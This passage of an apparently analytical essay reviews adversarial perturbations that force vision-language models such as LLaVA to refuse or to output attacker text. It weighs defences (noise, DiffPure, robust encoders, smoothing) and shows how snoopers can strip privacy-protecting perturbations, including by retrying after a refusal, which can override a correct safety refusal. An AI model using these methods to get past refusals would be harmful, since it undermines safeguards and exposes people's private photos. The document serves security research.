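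It is surprising that such weak noise works, because the attacker's changes all push the loss in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel one another. By the rough approximation used above for transfer between models, this noise should have only about a six-hundredth of the perturbation's effect on a 224-by-224 image, so it can't work simply by offsetting the perturbation. More likely, the optimisation finds a very exact combination of pixel values, which even small random changes disrupt.

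If so, an attacker could add fresh random noise at every update, so that the finished image also works on noisy copies. Shao and colleagues didn't test this, and their figures apply only to images computed without a defence in mind. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) repeats a warning from earlier research that many defences give a false sense of security because they only obscure the gradients.

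The fine-tuning result is weak evidence for or against the idea that training can remove the effect. Shao and colleagues trained on 50 altered image-question pairs and tested on another 50. With 50 test pairs, a refusal rate of 60 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 per cent. They adjusted the alignment module and the language model, but not the vision encoder. They call this adversarial training, but that term usually means generating new attacks against the model as it changes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes that fuller procedure for LLaVA, with three attack steps per image and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Results from 50 fixed training examples can't show whether it would stop refusals, and overfitting to so few examples may explain the loss of accuracy.

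The 2026 paper by Shao and colleagues gives the same countermeasure figures, again for LLaVA-1.5 on VQA v2. It gives none for Phi-4-multimodal or Qwen2.5-VL, so these tests don't show whether noise works as well on the newer models.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two defences against QAVA, their wrong-answer attack, but test neither. The first is adversarial training of the alignment module alone, which would take fairly little compute because it leaves out the language model. The second is suppressing the module's output when a question is unrelated to the picture. Against a refusal image, this might restore answers to unrelated questions, such as the one about ignoring rules, but it would not help with questions about the picture, such as one about the woman's umbrella.

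### Do the defences cost too much?

Shao and colleagues conclude that the countermeasures are insufficient because they sacrifice accuracy, speed or both. A fall in accuracy from 0.92 to 0.80 would be a large loss for a commercial service, but the size of the fall is uncertain. If they used their usual 100 pairs, and we treat the two measurements as independent, the true loss could be anywhere from about 3 to 21 percentage points. The differences between 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82 are too small to show whether noise or DiffPure reduces accuracy more.

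The conclusion also depends on the operator cleaning every image. Because refusals are visible, a service could instead process each image normally, then add noise and ask again only if the reply is an unexpected refusal. LLaVA-1.5 refused none of the questions about clean VQA v2 images, so this rule would have left its accuracy on them at 0.92.

The next table estimates each policy's accuracy for different shares of altered images. It uses the refusal rate of 0.88 for general surrogate questions and the accuracy of 0.03 that Shao and colleagues measured on altered images. It also assumes that, once noise removes the refusal, the model answers as accurately as it does on a clean image with added noise. They didn't measure this, and the noise might instead turn some refusals into wrong answers.

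| Share of altered images | No defence | Noise on every image | Noise only after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

On these assumptions, retrying after a refusal is the better policy until about 65 per cent of images are altered. Above that, it does worse because it misses altered images that cause a wrong answer instead of a refusal. Retrying also adds little computing time, since fewer than 1 per cent of questions would need a second attempt if 1 per cent of images were altered.

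The main difficulty is that some refusals are correct. If a model declines a dangerous request, retrying with a noisy image gives it another chance to comply, so the operator would first have to check separately that the request is harmless. Abstentions are simpler, because a model that can't read the number on a bus should still reply "unknown" after the operator adds noise. If the reply changes from "unknown" to a confident answer, the image is worth inspecting.

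An attacker who expected a retry could optimise the image to withstand noise, as described above. Neither paper by Shao and colleagues tests the retry policy, with or without such an attacker, so the case for it rests only on reasoning. Still, that reasoning shows that the papers' accuracy figures don't establish that the defences reduce accuracy too much to be practical.

Better cleaning methods might also have smaller drawbacks. The tests on refusal images used only plain Gaussian noise and the original DiffPure from 2022. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) presents a way to clean attacked images for VLMs by deliberately adding noise, without training a separate model. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) adapts diffusion cleaning to VLMs. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a method called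 TTC, in which the defender uses CLIP to compute a counter-perturbation and adds it to the image.

Shao and colleagues also consider telling users to take images only from trusted sources. They point out that even a large, trusted company may have a motive to alter images if it sells a competing model.

### Training the encoder to resist

A developer can instead replace the vision encoder with one trained to withstand perturbations. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced a method called FARE, which fine-tunes the CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses:

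min over φ, max over δ, of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one. For each training image, the inner step finds the perturbation that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean image. The outer step adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. CroPA also uses two opposing steps, but here the training helps the defender. Because the new encoder's output stays close to the original's, a developer can use the new encoder in an existing VLM without retraining the language model.

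With ordinary CLIP and a budget of 4/255, attacked images made LLaVA output the attacker's text, such as "Sell your stocks.", whatever the picture showed. With FARE, the attack failed and the captions were quite similar to those for clean images, which shows that the model still described the attacked pictures properly. The tests of noise and DiffPure provide no such evidence. An earlier method, TeCoA, resisted the attack equally well but produced worse captions even for clean images.

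Later research used larger encoders and more extensive training. In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), targeted attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and failed on two versions with large, robustly trained encoders, even at high budgets. Ordinary CLIP still gave the best results on clean images, so robustness involves a trade-off here too. According to the study, FARE preserves accuracy on clean images by keeping the new encoder close to the old one, but this limits how robust the encoder can become.

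*Double Visual Defense* (2025) applied adversarial training both when training the encoder and when teaching the VLM to follow instructions. All the robust versions of LLaVA that it compared resisted the targeted attack at smaller attack budgets, and clear differences appeared only at 16/255, the budget Luo and colleagues used for CroPA. At that level, a model trained with a budget of 8/255 did best, and its performance on clean images remained close to that of ordinary LLaVA.

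Progress on answering questions under attack has been slower. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) compares several robust encoders at a perturbation limit of 8/255, the same limit Shao and colleagues used for refusals. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP failed almost completely. The study's own method, DAFT, did best on average, but its accuracy on visual questions was only 1.4 points above FARE's and 0.6 points above TeCoA's.

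The attacks in these studies targeted arbitrary strings, and the models were mostly writing captions. An image that forces the same text for every question is harder to compute than one that works for a single prompt, so an encoder that blocks the easier attack should usually block the harder one. This may not hold if safety training makes an apology easier to force than a string like "Sell your stocks." Running MLLM-Refusal against LLaVA with a FARE encoder would test this.

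### Is a guarantee possible?

All these results come from particular attacks, and a better attack might still succeed. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, asks the model about all of them and returns the most common reply. For a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, the standard guarantee is:

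R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that produce the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. No perturbation smaller than R can change the winning label. A perturbation's size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

Shao and colleagues left smoothing to future work because a VLM replies in sentences, and it isn't obvious how to count votes among sentences. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes using a second model to sort the replies into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or to group replies that mean the same thing. An operator could put "unknown", "not sure" and every kind of apology into one class. The paper also derives how many noisy copies the guarantee requires and finds that 100 to 1,000 times fewer can be enough,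 with little loss. It tests the method on jailbreak-style attacks.

However, the guarantee is far too small for the perturbations discussed here. With σ = 0.02 and 99 per cent agreement among the copies, R is about 0.047. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224-by-224 image by 8/255 has a length of about 12.2, roughly 260 times R. To cover it at the same level of agreement, the operator would need a σ of about 5.2, which is more than five times the whole range from black to white and would destroy any picture. An operator may still find noise useful in practice, as Shao and colleagues did, but can't guarantee that it will stop every perturbation within the attacker's limit.

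### When the snooper uses the countermeasures

When the owner of a photograph has added the perturbation to protect it, the countermeasures help a snooper, because removing the perturbation lets the snooper analyse the picture again. Luo and colleagues proposed making models answer "unknown" when asked about details such as an address or gender, but they didn't test whether a snooper could undo the change.

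In their 2026 paper, Shao and colleagues define the threat more precisely as a snooper who uses an open model to extract names, locations and other private details from personal images in bulk. They focus on open models because these make bulk analysis cheap, whereas commercial services usually limit requests and are more likely to detect suspicious patterns.

They acknowledge that a snooper could use noise, DiffPure or fine-tuning to get round the protection, but again argue that these methods reduce accuracy and efficiency. This argument is much weaker for a snooper than for a commercial service. Suppose a snooper asks one question about each of 100,000 photographs. If accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.80, correct answers fall from 92,000 to 80,000, which is still a very large collection of private information. A snooper who adds noise only after a refusal would lose even fewer correct answers.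 Doing so risks overriding a correct refusal, which is a complication for a service but is unlikely to trouble a snooper.

For a single photograph, the snooper can also add different noise several times, ask the question each time, and keep the most common answer. The owner needs every attempt to fail, because a consistent answer from some of them is enough for the snooper.

Protecting a photograph also takes far longer than trying to remove the protection. An owner who doesn't know what questions will be asked needs about 46 minutes of GPU time per image on LLaVA-1.5, while a snooper can add random noise in a tiny fraction of a second.

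The snooper can also wait for a newer model. The owner computes the perturbation for the models available when the photograph goes online, and refusal images hardly ever work on models they weren't computed for. A model released two years later will therefore probably answer questions about the photograph, even if it is no more robust than the older ones. The owner can compute a new perturbation for it, but can't replace the copies that snoopers have already downloaded.

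Uploading a photograph may remove the protection even if a snooper does nothing. Social networks commonly resize and compress photographs, which also makes small changes to pixel values. If noise of about 5/255 is enough to stop the refusals, strong compression might be too. Shao and colleagues tested only the three countermeasures in the table in their two papers, so owners don't know whether their photographs would still be protected after uploading.

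### What happened to earlier cloaking tools

People have tried to protect pictures with small perturbations before. Bai and colleagues trace this research through image classification, image retrieval and object detection. In these fields, it grew out of the concern that a photograph can reveal a location or personal attribute even after its owner has checked it for obvious private content. Shao and colleagues cite two of the best-known tools, both aimed at face recognition, as parallels to their own work. Fawkes (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) alters a person's photographs so that a face-recognition model trained on them learns misleading features and later fails to recognise the person in ordinary pictures. LowKey (Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) makes it harder to match someone's posted photographs with new ones.

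Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested both tools in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* and concluded that they gave a false sense of security. Their main objection is that the owner alters a picture only once, but the alteration must work against every later model. They showed that a company could wait for better face-recognition technology, which defeated the protection on pictures collected earlier. A company that could run the cloaking tool could also train a model to resist it, or learn to detect the altered pictures.

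Tools that protect artists' styles have met similar objections. Glaze, from a team at the University of Chicago, perturbs artworks so that an image generator trained on them imitates the wrong style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and other tools and found that simple, readily available steps, such as enlarging the image with an upscaling model, greatly weakened the protection. The Glaze team also warns that future algorithms may overcome the tool.

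These tools mostly interfere with training, whereas a refusal image acts on a finished model when someone asks it a question. This makes a refusal image easier to defeat in one respect, because the snooper doesn't have to train anything and sees at once whether a countermeasure has worked. But the owner benefits because a refusal image doesn't depend on what they have done with other pictures, while face recognition can succeed if a company finds enough unaltered photographs of the same person. The objection about timing applies to both methods.

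### Is it worth making bulk analysis more expensive?

The best reply to these objections is that protection can be useful without being unbreakable, just as a bicycle lock stops thieves who don't have the right tools. A snooper who runs one open model on millions of photographs may not bother to examine the refusals, particularly if unprotected pictures are plentiful. Shao and colleagues make a modest version of this claim when they call their method a "practical, front-line defense".

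The strength of this argument depends on how much the protection adds to the snooper's costs. If 1 per cent of a million photographs are protected and the model refuses 86 per cent of the questions about them, a snooper who asks one question per photograph has to repeat only 8,600 questions, which adds less than 1 per cent to the computing bill. The protection therefore relies much more on the snooper's ignorance or indifference than on expense. It would also become less reliable as more people used it, because snoopers would have a stronger reason to add an automatic retry, and someone could build one into widely shared software.

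The protection would be harder to get around if the owner's image still worked after noise was added, or if it worked on many models. Optimising the image against several models at once is a step towards making it work on many, but it covers only models the owner already has.

Owners may also rely on the protection too much. If it stops 80 per cent of snoopers, an owner who feels safe enough to post five times as many sensitive photographs will face as many successful analyses as before. The protection is a small gain for someone who would have posted the same pictures anyway and can spare the computing time. A refusal image is the wrong tool for someone hiding from a particular person, because the threat there is a determined snooper. Cropping out a street sign or covering a house number takes a few seconds and removes the detail from every copy posted afterwards, so no model can read it,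 but human viewers lose it too.
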